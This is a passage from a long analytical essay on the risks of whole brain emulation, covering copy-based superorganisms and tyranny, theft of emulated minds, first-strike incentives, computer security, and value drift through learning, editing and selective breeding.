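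Copying might also solve the problem of succession, which has ended many tyrannies. In an essay on totalitarianism excerpted by Econlib (2005), Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes last only if they manage succession well. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their belief in the system, or fall dangerously behind. He concluded that the dangers are technology that makes succession easier and political movement towards world government. An emulated ruler could avoid succession by being restarted from a saved copy whenever he began to doubt the system.

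A ruler restarted from an old snapshot would have forgotten everything since it was taken, a serious handicap in an economy that doubles every month. A newer snapshot would keep more of that knowledge, but also any disloyalty that had developed. The regime could test each new snapshot before using it, but how long the regime lasted would then depend on how reliably the tests detected disloyalty. No emulation exists yet to try such tests on, so the claim that a tyranny of copies could last forever is supported only by argument.

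Gaining power is another obstacle. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a lasting regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a hypothetical world government, and then eliminate outside competitors and internal resistance. Copies would be most helpful in overcoming internal resistance. Shulman thinks superorganisms would have a different advantage against outside competitors.

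### Why heavy losses might not deter a superorganism

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If the attacker is a society of individuals who care about their own survival, each faces a 90% chance of death, and hardly any share of the spoils could make that worthwhile.

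Members of a superorganism, by contrast, would see deaths in the same war much as they see the deletion of copies on an ordinary working day. The surviving tenth would have the same aims as the dead nine-tenths, and could restore them from saved states as soon as there was hardware to run them on. If their economy doubled every month, they would be back to their original numbers in about three months and ten days, and would have no rival left.

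This result depends on there being only two powers. A third power that started at the same size and stayed out of the war would now be about ten times larger than the victor. The attacker also has to keep its archives and enough factories and power stations to rebuild. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson thinks emulations would fear the destruction of war even if they didn't fear death. An enemy could therefore try to deter a superorganism by threatening its hardware, archives or goals. Threatening the lives of its members would probably not be enough.

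### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Shulman gives the benefits of superorganisms nearly as much space as the dangers. For example, two governments that distrust each other, each staffed by copies from its own clan, would both like to ban a dangerous technology. The ban would be useless without inspections, but each side fears that the other's inspectors will bring home military secrets.

Under his scheme, copies from both clans inspect together. They run inside an open-source program designed to protect them from tampering, and all of them can examine the same sensory feeds. Each inspector can independently warn the outside world of a violation. Their messages are public and too short to contain a hidden code. Afterwards the inspectors revert to their saved states and forget what they saw. Each country can therefore let them in while revealing only whether it has kept the treaty.

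Hanson describes a smaller version of the same idea, called a safe. Two copies enter a sealed computer, one shows the other its secret evidence, and only a yes or no comes out. Human inspectors can't guarantee that nothing else they learn will get out. The weak point in both designs is presumably the hardware, since a country that controlled it might feed the inspectors false pictures.

Shulman thinks that if enough superorganisms joined such treaties, they could together form what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. One of the paper's examples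 is an uploaded person who becomes superintelligent through enhancement and then dominates the world.

Superorganisms would want an enforceable treaty because competition could ruin them too. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a group that refuses a change that would make its minds more productive may go out of business, even if the change risks insanity or altered values. In space, the groups that devoted all their resources to colonising faster would reach new resources first and use them up on further colonisation. A treaty would let all the groups refuse to compete in these ways together.

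### How much Hanson's reply weakens the argument

Hanson replied to Shulman in October 2011. He reads Shulman as treating a mind's values like a small file that a large organisation can easily store in every part. Hanson doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a mind. When the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may also diverge, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. This is a good objection to any superorganism whose members live long and learn a lot. Shulman's short-lived copies avoid most of this divergence, but only because they learn very little.

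Hanson also objects that if every worker is a short-lived copy of one central emulation, the group can't easily merge what different specialists have learned into a single mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than the best specialist in that job, and innovation suffers. This seriously weakens the claim that superorganisms would take over a competitive economy. The handicap matters less for guards and riot police, whose work changes slowly. It would also no longer protect anyone once a regime had no competitors left, because no rival could then profit from the regime's stagnation.

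Hanson also sees history as evidence against very large united groups. A single brain has well-integrated values, a family or species much less so, and teams and firms are more united than nations. But none of those groups could start each member from the same tested mind, so the pattern is weak evidence about groups that could. He adds that evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, and that making them even more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. That may be true, but a police state might gladly accept less agile minds in exchange for more loyalty.

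He also points out that creatures with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. But armies already coordinate through ranks, orders and radios. A ruler who fears a mutiny lacks reliably loyal soldiers, and copying would supply them.

Hanson's strongest argument is that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains of a superorganism. Before its creation, an emulation could agree to start with certain resources and to end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have lived on similarly harsh terms for millennia, starving if their land yielded too little. Accepting such terms peacefully takes far less devotion than belonging to a superorganism. If Hanson is right, Shulman has not shown that ordinary emulations would lose to superorganisms, since they too could use spurs (copies made for short tasks).

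Contracts need a government to enforce them, though, and the political worry is that someone will seize control of that government. No higher authority enforces contracts between states. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against Shulman's economic claims than against his account of the army and police.

Hanson concedes at most that emulation organisations might be somewhat larger than today's. In a later addition to his post, he accepts that all the workers doing some range of tasks may be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and would therefore coordinate a little better, but he sees no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. But a coup doesn't require coordination across a civilisation, and if soldiering is one of those tasks, all the soldiers might be copies of the same person.

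*The Age of Em*, which Hanson published five years after his reply, makes the political risk look larger. He expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust family members or identical twins. He thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, because leaders could run faster than their subjects and put spurs (copies made for a short task) in positions of trust. He also expects clans to need strong policies against nepotism, and shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities. These shifts would offer some protection by keeping any one clan from ruling for long. His case against a single world-spanning superorganism is fairly persuasive, but it gives much less reason to rule out one clan taking over one state.

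### What competition could do without a central authority

Keeping power divided is also risky. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition among uploads might remove what makes life valuable, even without a war or a tyrant.

In the first, engineers learn to separate parts of uploaded minds, such as arithmetic, language or decision-making, and sell them as services. Uploads that buy these abilities work more cheaply than uploads that keep whole minds, which lose out over time. Eventually the economy might be rich but consist of highly capable assemblies of modules, none of them conscious. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society". He admits that modules might work well only when fitted closely together, in which case minds of roughly human form could survive.

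In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no pleasures. Humour, love, games and friendship helped our ancestors reproduce, or at least did little to hinder them. Emulations reproduce by copying, perhaps doubling their numbers within days, so the successful ones may be those that want only to do repetitive work.

Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive among uploads as displays of ability, the way a peacock's tail shows good genes. Many such displays serve sexual selection, and uploads don't need sex to reproduce. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities with fewer resources than a display takes. And some extravagant displays, such as the ceremonial destruction of property, are worthless in themselves.

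Checking copies for errors would not prevent either outcome, because a perfectly copied mind can still change as it learns. Some of the first people to upload might also willingly give up leisure to have more copies. Bostrom would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise whole, conscious minds, but a country that did this alone would fall behind its competitors. If it started at the same size as a rival whose economy doubled every month, and its growth rate were a tenth lower, its economy would be less than half the size of the rival's after one year and less than a fifth after two. He concludes that only a singleton could keep such a policy going.

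Superorganisms would therefore reduce the danger from unrestrained competition, as Shulman says, but increase the danger of world rule by someone with objectionable values. Bostrom points out that when a state becomes tyrannical or stagnates today, other states can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and its reformers can learn from more successful societies. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. He suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within itself as insurance. He still thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form some kind of singleton.

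The danger of a tyranny staffed by copies is better supported than the danger that evolution will favour mindless or joyless workers. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to think evolution will favour such workers by default, and that even if it does, what policies to support now is a separate question. The case for worrying about tyranny depends less on speculation about evolution. Such a tyranny would need faithful emulation, cheap hardware, reliable loyalty tests, and a person or group already close to power. Seeking a world authority early, mainly to prevent Bostrom's scenarios, would therefore mean accepting the better-supported risk to avoid the less supported one. Limited treaties with joint inspection are a more cautious start, although they may not hold back competition for long if countries can leave them.

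Competition might give emulations inhuman values while they were still trying to build a singleton. Shulman thinks humanity might do best to select, test and cultivate the earliest emulations for benevolence. On his account, later superorganisms would grow from those few people, so the choice of whom to scan first would matter a great deal.

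## Theft, security failures and war

Carefully choosing the first people to scan would achieve little if someone then stole the copies. A saved state is a file, and anyone with that file and the software and computers to run it could run a copy of the person. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked what might make the arrival of emulation catastrophic. Much of their answer concerns computer security, a field in which Peter Eckersley worked. It rests on argument because no emulations exist yet.

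Eckersley and Sandberg give special weight to CPU cycles, the processing time a computer supplies. An emulation needs processing time to think, and its owner needs more of it to run more copies. The two think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in CPU cycles, but they expect its arrival to destabilise relations between states if cycles are easy to steal.

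Suppose two countries each have enough computers for a million emulations. If the computers are secure, a country that wants more emulations has to build more machines, and its rival can see this and do the same. Bombing the rival would destroy the machines, which are most of what an attacker would want. If the computers are insecure, one country could break into the other's machines, erase the emulations there and replace them with copies of its own. It would then have two million emulations and its rival would have none, giving it a larger workforce for the next intrusion. Even a country that only wanted to be left alone would have a reason to attack early. Eckersley and Sandberg's paper includes a scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum.

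Their advice on openness also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be made secure. If so, they think publishing the technology would make it safer. Many groups could then build emulations at about the same time, so none would have a long lead, and outsiders could look for faults in the code. If insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", they think openness may be more dangerous, because a thief who could download the software would need only a stolen mind and some stolen computers, and would have more places to steal from. They tentatively favour open research and free software, because they see some reason to think computers can be secured.

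### Why the order of arrival matters

Emulation needs fast enough computers, a scan of a brain, and a model that turns the scan into a working mind. The first owner's advantage depends heavily on which of these comes last.

If affordable hardware arrives after the scan and the model, the first emulation will probably use all the computing its owner can afford. Suppose the cost of computing halves every two years. The owner can then run two copies on the same budget after two years and four after four years, while rivals catch up and governments write laws. But if the scan or the model arrives ten years after the hardware becomes affordable, the owner can run 32 copies on that budget on the first day. After a twenty-year delay, the owner can run 1,024 copies, or one copy at about 1,000 times human speed. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think that emulation would broadly be safer if it came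 sooner, when slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

Hardware now looks unlikely to be the last requirement for emulation to be met, since computing is already the smallest obstacle and the processors that companies buy for de novo AI could also run emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the remaining work into scanning and modelling, and predicts that scanning a human brain will remain a large physical undertaking however good the methods become.

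If slow scanning were the last obstacle to emulation, rivals would have some warning, because a project with thousands of electron microscopes is hard to hide. If the last obstacle were instead a missing brain model, and laboratories had already scanned many people, one discovery might turn all those scans into emulations within weeks. Eckersley and Sandberg think this order may still be safer because the initial population would be larger, though they call the prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. A varied population would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate, but that benefit would disappear if one company held all the scans. Once the model was published, a thief could also run a scan stolen years earlier and hold the resulting person captive.

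*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) complicates the claim that sooner is safer. It simulated many possible histories, drawing the uncertain quantities at random. Early arrivals tended to be cases where a coarse model of the brain was enough, while late arrivals were more likely to be held up by computing. Emulation that arrives late because brains need enormous computers would spread gradually. Delay is dangerous when the computers are ready before the neuroscience is.

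Some people fear that a malicious person could copy himself millions of times. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, replies that so many copies would be expensive to power and maintain. This is true while computers are scarce, but the reply is weaker if there is surplus hardware, or if the copies run on stolen computers and someone else pays for them.

### What a stolen emulation would mean

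A person whose saved state was stolen might never find out. The stolen copy would wake with all her memories up to the snapshot, on a machine whose owner controlled everything it saw and whom it could speak to. The thief could delete it, edit it or restart it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind-theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and the loss of what they had invested in themselves. The victim would find it hard to protect her secrets even after the theft, because the thief could ask the copy what new passwords or negotiating position she would probably choose.

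Hanson thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from enslaving emulations. In the invented example of the contract lawyers, once copying has pushed pay for a year of legal work down to the $5,000 rent on the hardware, a thief who rents computers earns nothing from an unpaid lawyer. But a thief who also steals the computing time keeps the whole $5,000 for each year of work, or $5 million per calendar year if the copy runs at 1,000 times human speed. Theft would also be profitable early on, while copies were scarce and pay was still far above the rent. Hanson's argument therefore applies to a mature market with secure hardware.

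Governments would have other motives for theft. If a human scan cost trillions of dollars, stealing a copy of a rival's would be by far the cheapest way to catch up. A government could staff a whole weapons laboratory with copies of one stolen engineer. A stolen copy of a soldier could be even more damaging if the rival had staffed its army from a single saved state. The thief could study how the copy responded to threats and bribes, and the results would apply to the entire army, just as the rival's own loyalty tests did.

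Such theft might stop the first owner from keeping a monopoly. The risk of theft would also give that owner a reason to use its lead quickly, before losing it.

Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports on Sandberg's talk about the ethics of emulation, and warns that pirates could bootleg digital minds. A contributor to IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* wants his own upload to have strong encryption, a remote location-finder and a function that erases it if stolen. Encryption would protect stored copies well, but ordinary computers have to decrypt a program to run it. A captor could make the location-finder useless by disconnecting the machine from the network. The erase function might spare a stolen upload from captivity, but an attacker who learned to trigger it could kill the legitimate copies.

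The size of early emulations would give some protection against theft. If memory grows in proportion to the number of neurons, scaling up a simple mouse model gives 1.2 to 2.5 petabytes for a human. Moving that over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than a day, which might be long enough for the owner to notice. Running a stolen copy would also be difficult to hide, because the 1,200 processors it might need, at 700 watts each, would draw about 840 kilowatts, roughly what several hundred homes use. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* fears that people will keep emulations on private servers and do whatever they like to them undetected, which becomes realistic once the hardware fits in a cupboard.

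### Striking before a rival multiplies

Even without theft, emulation could give countries a reason to go to war early. Suppose two countries are equally strong, and one gets emulations that double its strength every month. After three months it is eight times as strong as the other. For simplicity, assume that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined strength, and that war destroys a fifth of everything worth having.

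If the neighbour attacks at once, it has a 50% chance of winning what is left after the war, so fighting is worth 40% of the prewar total. If it waits three months, its chance falls to one in nine, and fighting is worth about 9%. The leading country could prevent the war by promising its neighbour an even split. But both sides already know that in three months the leader could cut the neighbour's share to 9% without giving the neighbour a reason to fight. The neighbour may attack because it can't trust the promise, even if the leader intends to keep it. The leader, expecting an attack, then has a reason to strike first.

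These numbers are invented, and real governments rarely know their chances so precisely. A nuclear-armed neighbour could still retaliate after three months, so its position would decline much more slowly. The danger is greatest if emulations might eventually find a way to disable the neighbour's nuclear weapons.

Speed would make a crisis worse. While a human president spent a day consulting allies, fast emulations would have years to plan and to worry about the other side's plans. Intentions would also be hard to read. A government that ran a million extra copies to repair its software could within minutes reassign them to attack, so its neighbours might mistake even a defensive measure for mobilisation.

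Today's cyber conflict has some of the same features. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) states that warning of attacks is difficult, that surprise matters more than in other kinds of conflict, and that cyber weapons are likely to be used in first strikes. It also states that cyber conflict has not yet escalated out of cyberspace. Governments can now treat an intrusion as less than war partly because it seldom kills anyone. If an intrusion erased a million emulations, the survivors would see it as a massacre and might well retaliate with missiles.

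Sharing the technology early, or setting a verified limit on how fast each side adds hardware, would shrink the lead that makes waiting dangerous. Both measures work better if computers are secure, because a country that expected to lose its machines to an intruder would gain little from an agreement on how many each side can build.

### Cities that a few bombs could destroy

In his Scientific American essay, Baum objected that if emulations all lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson expects, a few big bombs could kill them all. He thought this new risk could outweigh any progress emulations made against existing dangers such as global warming and nuclear weapons, but called the calculation "murky". Hanson thinks that big cities would mean fewer small wars but more big ones. He also thinks that emulations' poverty would make war more likely, while their greater subjective age would make it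 less likely.

Emulations could protect themselves with backups. Hanson estimates that they could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, which is every 0.3 seconds at 1,000 times human speed. But a nuclear bomb that destroyed their city would also destroy any copies stored there. At that speed, a resident restored from a distant archive that updated once a day would lose almost three subjective years. That loss might be bearable, and it is far better than dying, as a human in the city would.

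More archives would also mean more targets for thieves. Suppose each archive independently has a 10% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being robbed in a given year. Storing a person in three archives instead of one would cut the chance of losing every copy from 10% to 0.1%, but raise the chance of at least one robbery from 1% to about 3%. Encrypting the archives and keeping parts of the key in different places would reduce the risk from theft.

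Backups also don't preserve the power of the people they save. The survivors would need computers to run on, and a country that had lost its cities would be at the mercy of any country that still had its own. An enemy might therefore still strike first, unless the victim could retaliate from somewhere else. Even the superorganisms Shulman describes, which would tolerate enormous casualties, would have this problem.

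Dispersal would help more against bombs, and it is cheaper than Baum's objection suggests. Hanson's limit of 15 kilometres for meeting without noticeable delay applies to minds running at 1,000 times human speed. The limit should be about 150 kilometres at 100 times human speed and 1,500 at ten times. If cost is proportional to speed, a population ten times as large running at a tenth of the speed does the same work for the same money. Uploads could therefore spread over a continent by running more slowly. But competition would favour speed, since a slow city would lose negotiations and contracts to a fast one.

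Neither reply holds if every city runs software with the same flaw. An attack on that flaw could reach all the cities at once, and perhaps the archives too if they were online. Offline backups and several independent versions of the software would limit the damage.

### Whether computers could be secured

In 2014, Eckersley and Sandberg leaned towards optimism. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less encouraging, although it probably predates any emulation by decades.

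Today's closest equivalent to a saved state is probably a file of model weights, the learned numbers that contain an advanced AI system's abilities. Like a saved state, it is expensive to make and cheap to copy. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in discussions of AI and cyber risk were worried that frontier AI companies did not protect their weights as well as the weights' strategic value warranted. Many laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or a startup. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

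Most other organisations are probably easier targets. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), AI might let some well-equipped companies prove mathematically that their software is free of certain flaws, but most companies rely on old software and have too few security staff. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* says that major infrastructure failures are rare more because potential attackers hold back than because defences are sound. This is worrying for emulation, because a stolen workforce of emulations would be worth far more to those attackers than any current target.

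Better AI could favor either attackers or defenders. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the work that now overwhelms them, but calls this "far from guaranteed". *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that if the best AI tools stay expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them across all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Defenders would face the same problem with emulated engineers if these were expensive, but might overcome it if they were cheap enough to check everything.

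This evidence has different implications for the two things Eckersley and Sandberg want secured. A rich owner might be able to protect the few machines that run the first emulations even if most of the world's computers stay vulnerable. Vulnerable office computers would also be little use to an early thief, because an emulation needs many processors with very fast links. The computers worth stealing would be in large data centres, which have more money for security. As hardware improves, however, ordinary machines become able to hold an emulated person, and the organisations with the weakest security begin to matter.

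The insecure branch therefore looks more likely if emulation arrived in conditions like today's, and the case for complete openness is weaker than it seemed in 2014. But complete secrecy would lengthen the first owner's lead. Researchers could instead publish security designs and methods for animal brains with little risk, while keeping human scans offline and delaying the release of the software that runs them until independent teams had tried and failed to break into the machines.

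## Whether an emulation would keep its original's values

Even if good security protected an emulation of a carefully chosen person from theft, its values might gradually change, which writers on the subject call value drift. Its values could also differ from the original's on the first day because the copy was imperfect. Later they could change as the emulation lived through subjective centuries, as someone edited its software, or as someone bred altered copies of it and kept the ones that worked best. Psychologists have measured how much people change in ten years, and neuroscientists have tested how far a brain's wiring determines its activity, but claims about editing and breeding rest only on argument.

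### Filling the gaps in a scan

The builders of an emulation would have to use a scan to infer much of what its neurons do, and they could use machine learning for part of this work. They would give the unknown quantities trial values, run the simulated brain, and adjust the values until it matched recordings or did a task well.

One argument against this method is that it adds abilities faster than it adds human qualities. Many different settings will let a circuit do its job, but only a few resemble those of the scanned brain. It is also easier to test whether a model solves a problem than whether it does so the way the scanned person would. Training would therefore tend to produce a model that works but is not the same person.

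Neuroscientists understand the fast electrical activity of neurons better than the slower changes behind learning, in which cells grow new contacts and switch genes on and off over minutes, hours or days. Suppose the builders copy the electrical activity correctly and invent a learning rule that performs about as well as the human one. The emulation might act like its original for thirty seconds and then begin to diverge, because each experience would change it differently from how it would have changed the original person. After a subjective year, it might be a capable mind whose values are not those of any particular person. The builders could avoid this by leaving learning out, but the emulation would then be unable to form a new idea or remember a conversation.

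A theoretical study, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, gives this worry some support. The researchers trained one artificial network to reproduce the activity of another with the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. They found that the wiring often wasn't enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a specific task. Also recording some of the neurons should narrow the possibilities, but the builders of a human emulation would have few such recordings.

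Work on the fly's visual system is more encouraging. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, researchers built a model with wiring from a connectome and set the unknown quantities by training it on a task. The trained model correctly predicted properties of real cells, including which direction of motion certain neurons respond to. It predicted these directions poorly when the researchers kept the wiring but chose the unknown quantities at random, and when they trained it with only a coarse map of which types of cell connect. Training can therefore recover properties of real cells if the map is detailed and the researchers know what the circuit is for.

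That last condition would be hard to meet for a person's values. Engineers can define motion detection as a task and score a model on it, but nobody can define a task that a model can do well only by loving one particular sister, or by distrusting the police exactly as much as the original did.

Testing would catch some failures. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year takes less than nine hours, so testers could watch an emulation learn for subjective decades before giving it any responsibility. But the standard scanning method destroys the brain, leaving no living original for comparison, so testers could only check whether the emulation had changed more than people ordinarily do. This might expose a mind that was becoming alien, but would probably miss one that had become a little colder than the original.

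### Models built from a person's words

The builders could also train an emulation on records of what its original said and did. Researchers already model individuals from such records without brain data, and often call the models digital twins. Like the chatbot trained on a diary, a twin is based only on what the person has disclosed and the language model's general information about people. Twins are therefore good evidence of how much a person's words reveal about her, but they are poor evidence about emulations.

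The best measurement so far is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised using newer models). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The same people took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers then gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview and survey answers, except the answers to the questions they were testing, and told it to answer as that person.

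| Who or what answered | Survey answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer every time | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| An open-weight model, given the same material and trained on other participants' answers to the test questions | 75.2% |
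| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always give the same answers two weeks later, so 79.5% is a more sensible target than 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 closed about two-thirds of the gap between the score from always giving the most popular answer and that target. This is a good result for two hours of conversation.

The simulations did much worse at predicting what people did in games, where players decided how much money to share with a stranger, how far to trust one, and whether to contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations that used interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people who repeated the games two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The interviews and surveys had helped the model predict people's stated beliefs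 but not how they used their money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express without showing how these translate into behaviour when something is at stake. That behaviour is what matters in deciding whether to give such a model power.

Other tests have been less favourable. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared them with the same people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between twins and humans was only 0.20. This was a harder test because the correlations compared different people on the same question, so knowing which answers are popular didn't raise a twin's score. On a separate accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, against 0.746 for models that had only 14 demographic facts and 0.629 for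 random answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a model predicting personality can achieve a low average error by guessing near the middle of the population, so a low error doesn't show that it has captured anyone in particular.

A twin could still convince the family of the person it imitates, and a company might sell it as an upload, even though it would be a different person who shared most of the original's stated opinions.

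### Ten years in less than four days

Even a perfect copy would go on to have new experiences. Running at 1,000 times human speed, it would live through ten subjective years in 3.65 days and a century in 36.5 days. The people who appointed it would hardly change in that time.

People change more in ten years than they expect to, according to *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013). The researchers surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly through the website of a popular television show. In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated how important ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism, were to them. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, for example 30-year-olds' predictions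 about their thirties with 40-year-olds' memories of theirs. At every age, people remembered more change than younger people predicted. The gap shrank with age but remained among people over 50.

Memory may exaggerate change, so the researchers compared their personality results with a separate survey that had tested 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. They used a measure of agreement on which 1 means that everyone scored the same both times. Agreement was 0.52 in the separate survey, 0.51 for people who recalled their past personalities, and 0.65 for those who predicted their future ones. People thus seem to have remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little, though the two surveys used different personality tests.

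Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that nobody had followed the same people to see whether their predictions came true, and that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Someone equally likely to become more outgoing or more shy would do best to predict no change. The researchers partly answered this second objection by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person and how much they expected to, and found the same gap. But they did this only for personality. The study of values did not check people's memories or address the problem of direction.

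A later study by Harris and Busseri (2019) followed the same American adults through three surveys, nine years apart, in which they rated their current life satisfaction and predicted their future satisfaction. Most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change, whereas the illusion is to expect too little. In their reply, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) restated their original finding as one about personalities, values and preferences. Life satisfaction is none of these, since people can become happier without wanting anything different. The illusion may therefore be real for values, but the evidence for that is weak.

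For emulations, how much people change matters more than whether they foresee it. Suppose every decade multiplied agreement with the starting personality by the same factor of 0.52, and nothing pulled people back towards their earlier selves. After five subjective decades, or about 18 days at 1,000 times human speed, agreement would be only 0.04, and the emulation's personality would be almost unrelated to its original's.

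This is surely too pessimistic, because part of the apparent change is noise in the tests. When Park and colleagues retested their participants after only two weeks, scores on a five-point personality scale had moved by an average of 0.30 points. Personality also becomes more stable with age, and Hanson expects emulated minds to grow inflexible after a subjective century or two. And personality is not the same as values, since someone can become calmer and more sociable while caring about the same people and causes.

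Two features of an emulation's life could change its values, however. No human has lived for three hundred years, so there are no data on what that much experience does to a person. And a fast emulation would find ordinary people nearly impossible to talk to. If a human took one minute to answer a question, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait almost 17 subjective hours. It would have to live among other fast minds or alone, and might gradually lose interest in people who seemed to stand still. Its owner could slow it down for conversations, but would give up much of the benefit of speed. It might be better to use the same hardware to run ten emulations at 100 times human speed instead of one at 1,000, so that they had company and each changed less per calendar year.

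### Editing a mind

An emulation that valued kindness would have good reason not to edit that value out, but could still weaken it by accident. Brain circuits rarely serve a single purpose, so an edit that improved concentration might also dull sympathy, and the edited mind might not miss the sympathy it had lost.

Emulations could guard against unwanted changes to their values in a way no human can, by editing one copy, leaving another alone, and comparing the two after a year of the same experiences. The unedited copy could then decide whether to accept the edit. This test would reveal large effects on values, but small ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift, and a hundred edits that each passed could together produce a different person.

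A mind can also become more capable without being edited. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) argues that an emulation could safely write itself software tools, as long as it understood why each one worked. Using a calculator, for example, doesn't change a mathematician's values. Wyeth doubts that such tools would let emulations keep up with AI developers who accept more risk, so emulations would eventually have to improve their own reasoning too, which he considers much harder to do safely.

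A commenter on Wyeth's post thought competition would make restraint impossible. Suppose one company employs only faithful human emulations, while its rival builds minds that can hold a million items in working memory, split themselves up and merge again. The rival's minds would no longer be human in any useful sense, but they would probably win. Wyeth replied that governments could ban reckless modifications, or that the first emulations could work out how to improve themselves without falling behind. Breaking the ban would be very profitable, as with the cap on copying. His second answer assumes that the emulations would have enough time to do this before their rivals catch up.

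Some emulations might use editing to prevent change, and the end of history illusion, people's tendency to underestimate how much they will change, suggests that they would do so too readily. In an experiment by Quoidbach and colleagues, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others said they would pay $80 to see the band they had liked best ten years before. Jarrett thought the comparison unfair because the second group knew how their old favourites had turned out. But if the illusion is real, an emulation might freeze its values in the belief that it had finished maturing.

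### Breeding for intelligence

Someone who didn't understand the brain well enough to edit it could still alter a thousand copies at random. They could then build each new generation from the copies that did best on hard problems, as in the training experiments Shulman describes. If this worked, the later generations would be clever enough to improve the method itself, and progress might accelerate until they far exceeded any human. Writers on AI call this an intelligence explosion.

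The tests in this process would measure only problem-solving, so an alteration that improved a copy's reasoning but weakened its conscience would pass. Suppose, for illustration, that each round has a 2% chance of letting through a serious change in values. The chance of completing 50 rounds without one would be about 36%. If the copies had a subjective month to attempt the problems in each round, 50 rounds would take about a day and a half at 1,000 times human speed.

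Breeding also seems likely to attract the wrong people. Since most random changes to a brain do harm, each round would produce many damaged or insane copies, and anyone horrified by this would refuse to continue. The earliest scans may also be risky, which would favour volunteers who take risks lightly. Caution might therefore be rare among the emulations able to start breeding. But people keen on uploading today often worry about AI safety too.

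Minds bred from human emulations would at least start with human values, which makes a partly good outcome more likely than if engineers had to specify a mind's goals from nothing. It could also make some outcomes worse, because people are capable of cruelty, and a bred mind might keep a human taste for power after losing the compassion that restrained it. The starting point might not even be human, since scientists would presumably emulate monkeys or apes before people, and someone might begin breeding with those.

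Hanson doubts that the method would achieve much. He thinks brains are too fragile for random changes to help, and that nobody will understand them well enough to choose better changes, although *The Age of Em* allows for about a thousand useful tweaks. Brains are less fragile than he suggests, since some people live fairly normal lives after surgeons remove half of the brain, but nobody has shown that random changes can improve one. I think Hanson is probably right about early emulations, when the hardware to run a thousand copies would be very expensive.

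There would also be time to intervene, because the copies must think to be tested. Emulated inspectors running at the same speed would have more than four subjective years to watch those 50 rounds. Long pauses between rounds would let each generation look for ways to protect its values before the next one began, and the breeders could stop while the copies were only slightly cleverer than people. These precautions would work only if everyone able to breed emulations adopted them.

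### Whether a copy would stay loyal to its original

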